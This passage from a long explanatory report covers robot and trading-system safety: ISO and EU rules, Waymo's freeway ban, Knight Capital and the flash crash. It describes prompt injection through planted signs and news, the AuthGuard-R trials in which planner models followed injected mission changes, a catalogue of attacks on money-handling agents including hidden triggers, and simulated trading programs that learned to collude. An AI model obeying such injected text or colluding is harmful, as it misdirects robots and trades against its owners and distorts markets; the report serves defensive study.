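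The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety controls by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of nonstop running. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a language model, because its possible inputs are too varied to test and an attacker may choose them.

These failure rates describe parts that wear out or break at random. Like Alice's checksum, they are of little use against an attacker. If an intruder raises the speed limit in both channels, the channels will agree on the wrong number. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant put malware called Triton on the separate controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers made a mistake.

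A robot's safety system needs protection from the rest of the robot. The computer that runs the AI model may need to read its safety limits, but it should not have permission to change them. Laflamme warned that an intruder who takes over the main computer of Unitree's G1 could also switch off its collision detection, which would mean that collision detection is not an independent safeguard.

### Stopping the robot

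A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while the safety system triggers a protective stop automatically. Robots need both. A worker might take a second to notice the danger and hit the button, and in that time an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. The stop must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must allow the machine to be restarted but must not restart it.

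Engineers must also decide what happens to the power when a robot stops. They can cut it at once, which is simple but may leave a heavy arm coasting. They can brake the arm under control and then cut the power. Or they can leave the power on and have the safety system check that the arm stays still, so that work can resume sooner. The Machinery Regulation requires the second method for a normal stop. It allows the third where the work demands it, as long as the stop is monitored.

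### How far away is far enough?

A protective stop helps only if it starts early enough. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a way to calculate the distance:

**distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance + allowances**

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop.

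- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres before the robot is still.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 0.15 metres while braking.

The total is 0.89 metres, so the robot must begin to react when the person is at least that far away. The allowances add to this distance to cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. A scanner at leg height can't detect an outstretched arm, so reach alone could add most of a metre.

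The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|
| The example above | 0.89 m |
| The robot moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard | 0.49 m |
| The person runs at 3 metres per second | 1.45 m |
| The system takes 2 seconds to react | 5.83 m |

Slowing down as someone approaches is a good strategy because it lets the robot keep working at closer range. But a system designed for people walking would start braking too late for someone running, and the robot could still be moving when they collide.

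A large language model might take roughly 2 seconds to process a camera image and decide whether to stop the robot. With that delay, the robot would need nearly 6 metres of clear floor in every direction. Few factories have that much space, so even a model that never made a mistake would be too slow for this job.

### Limiting force

Some jobs require people and robots to touch, such as when a worker guides the robot's arm by hand. The robot must then limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The permitted force depends on the part of the body, and is lower for the face than for the hand. It is also lower if the robot can trap someone against a table than if the person can recoil.

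Force limits make robots slower and restrict what they can carry. How well they protect people also depends on what the robot is holding. A push that is harmless from a padded gripper could cause a serious wound if the gripper held a knife. In a traditional factory, the engineer who installs the robot knows which tool it will use. A robot that picks up whatever a language model chooses may hold something the engineer never considered, so the safety system should also restrict which objects the robot can handle, or keep people away while it handles them.

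### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards organisation ANSI, the 2025 edition incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, divides robots into two classes for functional safety, and specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot.

The new edition adds requirements for cybersecurity, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". That should cover an attacker who changes the robot's speed limit, but probably not one who watches the factory through its camera, since spying doesn't make the arm dangerous. A factory that buys a compliant robot still has to protect its data.

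Many of the robots that have made news fall outside the standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the text of Part 1, excludes military, law enforcement, medical and consumer robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. It also treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because a tool such as a welding torch or saw adds its own dangers, which Part 2 covers.

The crate robot is an awkward case. ISO 10218 covers its arm, but not the hazards of driving that arm around on a mobile platform. The manufacturer has to look to other standards for the rest:

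| Robot | Main ISO safety standard |
|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a factory | ISO 10218 |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 |
| Service robot in a home or shop | ISO 13482 |
| Humanoid in a factory | ISO 25785-1, still in development |

ISO 13482 dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists a revised edition that was awaiting final approval in June 2026. The revised edition covers personal and commercial use and includes more on functional safety.

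### Why a humanoid is hard to stop

Cutting the power makes most factory robots safer. An arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold it in place, and a wheeled robot stays where it is. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall over, which can injure the person who pressed the emergency stop.

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine fixed in place or stable when it stands still. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a proposal for a new standard, identifies a gap between existing ones. ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Companies were already using self-balancing robots in workplaces when BSI published the proposal.

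ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is supposed to fill the gap. It covers machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, several steps away from publication. A European version is also under way, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links it to the Machinery Regulation. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes.

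A manufacturer can design a humanoid to kneel or sit before cutting its own power. This depends on the legs, sensors and balancing software all working. But people press an emergency stop because something has gone wrong, possibly in that same software. An intruder who controls the software could also prevent the robot from kneeling.

It is safer to assume that the robot may fall and to keep people out of the area where it could land. For a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, the 0.89-metre distance in the example would increase to about 2.6 metres, before any allowances. This is workable in a fenced part of a warehouse, but it defeats the purpose of a robot meant to work beside people.

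### The Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from January 20, 2027. Machines lawfully put on the EU market before that date can stay there, so it will take years before most robots in use meet the new rules.

The directive that the Regulation replaces was mainly about safety, but the Regulation also deals with attackers. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to danger.

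"Reasonably foreseeable" is open to argument, but some cases should be easy. A manufacturer could hardly claim that the attacks on Unitree's robots were unforeseeable. Prompt injection through a printed sign should also count as foreseeable, now that researchers have demonstrated it in public.

For machines that learn or change their own behaviour, the Regulation also requires a control system that keeps them within their "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in a dangerous way, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must also enable the machine to record data on its software's safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year, in case an authority asks for proof that the machine complies.

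An autonomous mobile machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect nearby people and obstacles, and some machines must do both. Where relevant, a remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its surroundings. The machine must not be able to run without this supervision function. It must also carry out its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, which limits what someone could do with a stolen supervisor password.

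The Regulation gives manufacturers a good reason to keep AI out of the safety system. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess it. A robot that uses a language model to plan its work, but relies on a conventional scanner and controller to protect people, avoids that assessment. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may argue about whether the term includes a vision model that was trained in the laboratory but no longer changes.

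A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard is normally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. But the European edition of ISO 10218-1 maps its requirements to the old directive, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still have to show separately how its robot meets the new rules on corruption.

In July 2026 the European Union required the Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for such AI will therefore come from the Machinery Regulation rather than the EU AI Act.

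### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation leaves out many robots. It doesn't apply to machines specially designed for military or police use, or to household appliances already covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, which probably include robot vacuums with Wi-Fi. It also focuses on physical safety, so it does little about a robot that spies on its owner.

The Cyber Resilience Act, from October 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, whether or not they can hurt anyone. As adopted, it bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable flaws and requires them to provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027.

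The duty to report attacks took effect earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. This should eventually improve the poor public record of attacks on robots, but a manufacturer can't report an attack that nobody has noticed, and a researcher's demonstration on their own robot doesn't count as an attack.

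### The wrong task, done safely

A robot can obey every limit on speed, force and distance and still do something its owner didn't want. The crate robot could carry a customer's order to the wrong loading bay without coming near anyone, and a hospital robot could take medicine to the wrong ward. The Machinery Regulation's "defined task" might help, but not if the manufacturer has defined the task as carrying crates around the building, because that includes carrying them to the wrong bay.

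*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a separate check for this problem. In its example, an operator tells a robot to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, outdated or planted. A safety system would accept the new route because it is safe to drive.

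AuthGuard-R works like this:

1. Software turns the request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the package, the permitted rooms and actions, and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally.
2. The language model plans the job and proposes an action. It can read the notice, but it can't change the signed mission.
3. Ordinary code converts the proposal into a standard form and records where each piece of information came from.
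4. An authorisation check compares the action with the mission. Station 103 isn't on the list, so the check rejects it.
5. A separate safety check decides whether an authorised action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both checks accept.

If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission. Like CaMeL, the system tracks where each piece of information came from.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested it with two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each trial included text from an untrusted source that was meant to change the mission, for example by naming another destination or object. The text came from fixed templates in half the trials. In the rest, another model revised it after each failed attempt.

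| Planner and attack | Planner followed the change | AuthGuard-R rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

Claude resisted most of the fixed attacks, but in all ten trials it followed the one that swapped the object. Its average of 18% doesn't show this weakness, which is all a thief would need to make the robot pick up a different package.

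The 109 rejections are a modest result, because once a destination is in a standard form, ordinary code should check it against a list correctly every time. It is harder to write a mission that captures what the operator wants and to make sure that the standard form matches what the robot will physically do. If the robot mistakes Room 103 for Room 101, the check will approve a delivery to the wrong room.

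The researchers ran into the first of these difficulties. In an early trial, the planner proposed returning to base, and AuthGuard-R accepted the action. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the battery was low but had left that condition out of the mission. When they added the condition and replayed the action, AuthGuard-R rejected it. A hospital would discover such a gap only after the robot had gone to the wrong place.

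Another test used 11 hand-written attacks, all designed to be physically safe. As intended, a safety check alone let all 11 through, while AuthGuard-R stopped them all. AuthGuard-R also accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven is too few to establish how often it would wrongly reject such actions. Even if they were a random sample of real work, the result would be consistent with it rejecting up to about a third of them.

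None of these tests used a robot or even a simulator, so they don't show how the system handles bad sensor readings or plans that change partway through a job. The idea is still good. A warehouse already has a list of which crate goes where, so comparing the robot's plan with that list would be easy. Writing a mission for a household robot whose owner asks it to "tidy up a bit" would be much harder.

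### Limiting where a machine may operate

Owners and regulators can also restrict where a machine works, without waiting for anyone to repair its software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves an "operational design domain" for driverless cars, which sets out where they may run. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* describes how the DMV expanded the domain for Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2025 to cover more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. In November 2026, the DMV removed freeways from that domain.

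The DMV acted after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed its permit on November 11.

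*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers paid service and driverless testing but leaves city streets open. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

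The freeway restriction was sensible. A car that misreads a closure is especially dangerous on a freeway because, unlike a factory arm, it can't simply stop. A stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard, and workers in a closed lane don't expect traffic. The restriction removes that danger, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

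Waymo had already tried to fix the problem once. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction areas. It later resumed them, starting in Phoenix. The November incidents were similar enough to suggest that whatever Waymo changed in between wasn't enough. An outside regulator was useful here because it could keep the cars off the freeway until it was satisfied, rather than leaving that decision to the company.

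The case also shows that boundaries are easier to enforce when the robot doesn't have to recognise them from its surroundings. A car can obey a ban on freeways by checking its map, but it has to recognise a temporary construction closure from cones, signs and flashing lights, and that recognition failed. Similarly, a wall or fixed zone keeps the warehouse's crate robot out of the break room even if its vision fails, while an instruction to avoid wet floors works only if the robot detects the water.

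## What goes wrong with automated trading?

Software faults, false news and reactions between trading programs had all caused serious trouble in markets before anyone used language models to trade. Trading agents are exposed to the same problems and introduce new ones.

### The path of an order

Suppose a customer tells a trading agent to buy 100 shares of Ford if the company reports good results. The order goes through six stages:

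| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent reads the news and the current price | The news is false or the price is out of date |
| Decision | The model decides that the results are good enough to buy | A planted instruction or memory changes the decision |
| Order | A tool turns the decision into an order for 100 shares | The tool orders 1,000 shares, or another company's |
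| Broker | The broker identifies the account and passes the order on | A thief with the account's key sends a different order |
| Exchange | The exchange matches the order with a seller | Other programs react and move the price |
| Confirmation | The agent learns that it owns the shares | The confirmation goes missing and the agent buys again |

A trading algorithm goes through the same stages, but it often replaces the model with a fixed rule, such as buying when the price rises 1% above its hourly average. Such a rule isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, but an attacker can still manipulate it with false prices.

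Mao and colleagues distinguish between a tool that gives an agent false data and a tool that alters the order after the agent has made a sound decision. Comparing several data sources might catch false data, but it would not catch an altered order. To catch that, someone has to compare the order actually sent with the one the agent chose.

### How much money do trading agents handle?

Trading algorithms have handled enormous sums for decades. In 2011 and 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, much of it automated.

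Trading agents are still a small part of the market. Robinhood first let customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and by late September about 150,000 customers, or about 0.5%, had opened accounts for them. *睡着觉也能炒股？* (卜), a Chinese news report on the September launch, describes Robinhood as the first broker to offer built-in trading agents to a mass audience without technical skills. The published figures count only accounts and actions, so they don't show how much money the agents manage.

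Some agents trade cryptocurrency from their own digital wallets, without a broker. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate of just over $3 million in payments between agents on Virtuals, one platform for such agents.

According to 卜, Robinhood plans to let customers give agents standing strategies to run repeatedly, for example overnight. It also plans to offer weekend share trading and cryptocurrency futures with up to ten times leverage. At ten times leverage, a 10% move against the customer wipes out their deposit. If Robinhood lets agents trade these futures, a customer could lose everything in the account while asleep, even if no one attacks the agent.

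### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a software update had missed one computer. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back almost a decade.

Knight's router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

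In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of about $115 each.

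Knight could have caught the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

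By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion, which were shares it didn't own and would have to buy later. Knight still had to close these positions after stopping the router, so the size of its loss wasn't yet settled. It eventually lost about 7% of their combined value. The orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

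Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the router. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013), far less than it lost on the trades.

The customers' orders were legitimate, and the fault came after the decision to trade, so a better model would not have helped Knight. A trading agent that sends its orders through a faulty router could suffer the same kind of loss.

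### Bad data and false news

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one of its trading desks was still using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to quote prices to the market on Monday morning. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that system, without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

An outsider can cause similar trouble with false news. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1% within minutes. The companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost some $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered almost as fast once the news agency and the White House denied the report, but anyone who had sold at the bottom had lost money.

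The hackers only needed access to a source that traders trusted, not to any trading system. Algorithms that scan headlines for alarming words, which many commentators blamed, probably made the fall faster. But people were reading the same tweet, so it is hard to say how much of the selling was automatic.

A trading agent could do better than a keyword scanner, because it can check whether other news outlets report the same explosion. But checking takes time, and a trader who sells first gets a better price if the news is true. Reading more sources also exposes the agent to more prompt injection.

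### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. Several programs did roughly what their owners had designed them to do, but together they caused the crash. It did not start with false news, unlike the tweet incident, or come from one company's broken software, unlike Knight's losses.

Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. That afternoon, a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, puts their value at over $4 billion in his statement *Crash Cart*. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

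The investor had set the algorithm to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. A busy market can usually absorb more selling, but high volume doesn't always mean there are many buyers. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute, it sells 4,500, even though no more people want to buy.

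FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official investigation, which found that high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds during the flash crash. That was about half of all trading in that period, yet together they bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Other programs, which looked for price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

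Chilton says there was "no one culprit", and later evidence supports this. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders about demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had been spoofing in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. How much he contributed is disputed, but his orders show that even genuine exchange data can mislead an algorithm.

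Trading agents built on similar models could make such interactions worse, because they may all react to the same false news. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, because their mistakes partly cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the mistakes being independent, and that agents with the same model may make the same mistakes. For example, if 1,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of misreading a headline and selling, about ten would sell by mistake. If they all ran the same model and read the same headline, nearly all of them might sell at once.

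### Attacks on trading agents

For their April 2026 survey, Mao and colleagues put together a catalogue of 12 ways to attack agents that handle money. They consider four of these the most immediate risks:

- Text in a news article or a cryptocurrency's name makes an agent carry out a transaction that its owner didn't authorise.
- A compromised tool gives the agent false data, such as a wrong price.
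- A tool changes the order or payment after the agent has decided on it.
- A malicious add-on quietly alters the agent's transactions.

Three other attacks are slower and often harder to detect. An attacker can distort a price feed slightly over a long period, bribe or control the agents that decide whether to release a payment, or get an agent to split payments so that they stay below the threshold for money-laundering checks. Losses from a distorted feed can add up even if each trade looks normal. An agent that overpays by 0.5% on 200 purchases of $1,000 each loses $1,000 in total.

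Another three attacks involve tricking an agent into misusing its signing key, exploiting a model's biases in negotiations with other agents, and using fake identities to build trust and then manipulate a market. Mao and colleagues treat the remaining two as more speculative. In one, hidden triggers in a model defeat its spending checks, and in the other, gaps in regulation help money launderers.

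The catalogue is a good list of things to test, but it doesn't show how often any of them happens. It counts confirmed incidents, demonstrations and experiments all as direct evidence. It also focuses on cryptocurrency, so some of the attacks matter less to a Robinhood customer. On many blockchains, for instance, strangers can see a transaction before it is final. An attacker who spots an agent's large purchase can buy first, then sell at the higher price that the agent's purchase creates.

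Agents with cryptocurrency wallets have already lost money. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control dashboard of aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X, and made the agent send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The agent's maintainer said the attack had not manipulated the underlying AI. The request came through a channel the agent was supposed to trust, so training the model to ignore strangers would have made little difference. The owner also couldn't ask a bank to reverse the transfer.

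In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) used simulated money to test how manipulated news affects automated trading. They built a trading algorithm that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of headlines. They ran it on 14 months of real market data and altered the headlines on a single day, in ways that a human reader wouldn't notice. The worst attack lowered the annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

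*TradeTrap* (2025) tested complete trading agents on historical US share prices, again without real money. Interfering with one part of an agent, such as the news it received or its record of what it owned, could lead it to put far too much into a few stocks and lose heavily.

These tests show that a small change in the data can do lasting damage to a portfolio. They give less evidence of how likely this is. A real attacker would first have to get the altered headline into a feed that the agent reads, and would usually want to profit from the trade rather than just reduce someone's returns. But the tests replay old prices, so they leave out the effect of the agents' own trades on prices, and that effect could make the losses larger.

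### Collusion that nobody programmed

A trading program can also break the rules, or at least their spirit, even when nobody has attacked it. Mao and colleagues mention recent evidence that agents told only to maximise profit can begin to behave in ways that resemble market manipulation. The most detailed work on this kind of problem is about trading algorithms that learn to avoid competing with each other.

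Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied this in a simulated market. A simple example shows what the programs stand to gain. Two traders both know that a share is worth $12. The price starts at $10 and rises by one cent for every share they buy:

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
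| Compete | 67 | $11.33 | $44 |
| Act as a cartel | 50 | $11.00 | $50 |
| One breaks the cartel | 75 and 50 | $11.25 | $56 and $38 |

Both traders earn more if they buy less, but each is tempted to buy more than agreed. Members of human cartels usually deal with this by talking to each other and threatening to punish cheats. Buying less also makes the price less accurate, since the price of a share worth $12 stops at $11.00 instead of $11.33.

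In the main simulations, two programs traded a new asset in each round. Both knew its true value, but they couldn't communicate or see each other's orders. A third trader placed random orders, and a market maker set the price. The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a score for every possible action in every situation. After each round, a program updated the score of the action it had just taken:

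**new score = 99% × old score + 1% × (profit now + 95% × best score available next)**

The programs often chose actions at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and measured collusion on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignored short-term news, the programs averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition.

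The two programs had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers forced one of them to trade aggressively for a single round, both traded aggressively in the next round and lost money. The programs could detect aggressive trading only from the previous round's price, and when the researchers hid that price, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the punishment sustained the collusion.

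In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs could infer too little from prices about what the other had done, so punishment didn't work. They still earned more than under competition because both became too cautious. If an aggressive trade happened to lose a lot of money, its score fell so far that the program rarely tried it again and never found out that the loss was bad luck. If the trade happened to make a lot of money instead, the program repeated it until the score became accurate. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

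### Would it happen in a real market?

Some of the criticism is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about blame, especially for artificial stupidity, but other investors face less accurate prices either way. Dou and colleagues note that competition law mostly depends on evidence of communication or shared intent, so this behaviour is also harder to regulate without an agreement.

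The objections about realism are more serious. The simulated programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized, which would take between three and 8,500 years at one round per second during US trading hours. Yang (2025), in conference slides that share the paper's title, asks whether anyone trains trading programs for that long and whether they would have enough data. Yang also points out that real market conditions keep changing, while the simulated market stayed the same.

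Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. This largely answers the objection about time, since one of their experiments took at most six hours on a large computer cluster. But their two programs learned by trading against each other. Rival hedge funds don't normally have access to each other's programs, so each program would have to cooperate with one it hadn't trained with.

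Newer methods may also learn much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two sellers whose algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price change a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned to punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable for one round. But the simulated sellers faced steady, predictable demand, which makes cheating much easier to detect than in a stock market full of random orders.

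These results don't apply directly to Robinhood's agents. The simulated programs updated their strategies after every trade, whereas a language model usually doesn't retrain itself on each profit or loss. The programs also traded enough to move the price, while a customer who buys $200 of Ford stock has no noticeable effect on it. Collusion in the simulations also weakened as the number of informed traders grew. Learned collusion is therefore most plausible in a market where a few large firms use learning algorithms and trade against each other every day.

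## What contains a trading system, and how well?

When an agent orders shares through a broker, both the broker and the exchange check the order, and either can refuse it. Most of these checks are ordinary code that compares the order with a numerical limit, so they work the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the trade.

| Layer | Who operates it | Can the trading system change it? |
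|---|---|---|
| Testing and permissions | The firm or customer that runs the system | Only if the owner gives it that access |
| Pre-trade controls | The broker, and often the trading firm too | Not the broker's |
| Kill switch | The trading firm's staff and the broker | Not if it runs on separate software |
| Price bands and halts | The exchange | No |
| Surveillance | The firm, the broker, the exchange and regulators | No, but it may trade in ways that surveillance misses |

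The separation is weaker when a firm is its own broker, as Knight Capital was, because the same company owns the trading system and the limits on it. The firm has to keep them apart and also make sure that the limits are connected, which Knight did not do.

### Testing and permissions

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test each new or substantially updated algorithm away from their live systems before using it. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many securities and exchanges it trades.

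The firm must record who made each material change and who approved it. Someone must review the change before it goes live, and such a review might have caught the server that Knight's technician missed. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades of the past six months.

These tests suit fixed rules better than language models. A firm can replay last year's prices through a fixed rule and see exactly what the rule would have done. A language model may react differently to the same news worded differently, and nobody can test every wording.

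The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, treats retraining a machine-learning component, or replacing an outside provider or data feed, as a change that may require new tests in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. This matters for a firm that rents its model from an AI company, because the model may change even when the firm's own code has not. ESMA says the firm remains responsible for rented software and should be able to suspend trading without the provider's consent.

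A firm can't avoid these rules by having a trader approve each order before it goes out. In ESMA's view, trading is still algorithmic if a computer chose the order's price, timing or quantity. A program that only suggests investments falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

RTS 6 does not require a private customer to test anything. Someone who connects an agent to Robinhood can let it trade on the first day. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit connected agents. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* says customers are ultimately responsible for the agent's trades.

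Containment therefore depends more on permissions. At launch in May 2026, a connected agent could only buy shares and sell those it had bought, using money in its dedicated account. As long as the agent can't borrow, the customer can't lose more than the account holds. But Robinhood added options soon afterwards, according to Finder. The most a customer can lose by buying an option is its price, but selling one can sometimes lead to much larger losses. The account reliably caps losses only if the broker also restricts what the agent can trade.

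### The broker's pre-trade controls

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires these checks. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, applies the rule both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that give others direct access.

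The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), has much in common with RTS 6:

| | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Price collars, for single orders and over a period |
| Size | Reject orders that are too large | Maximum value and volume per order |
| Repetition | Reject orders that look like duplicates | Limit the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeats |
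| Credit | Limits on total exposure for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit limits based on the firm's capital and strategy |
| Who controls the checks | The broker, with a narrow exception | The trading firm; for clients with direct access, also the provider |
| Testing | Review at least once a year | Before release, after substantial updates and once a year |
| Kill function | Not mentioned | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

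The US rule requires brokers to keep the checks under their "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but not the price, size and credit checks. In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must pass their orders through its own controls, whatever controls the clients have, and only that firm may change the limits.

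This arrangement is very useful against a hijacked agent. Even if an attacker persuades the agent that its limit is now $10 million, the broker's computer will still enforce the old limit. Someone who steals the agent's key can't raise the limit either, unless that key also gives access to the broker's risk settings.

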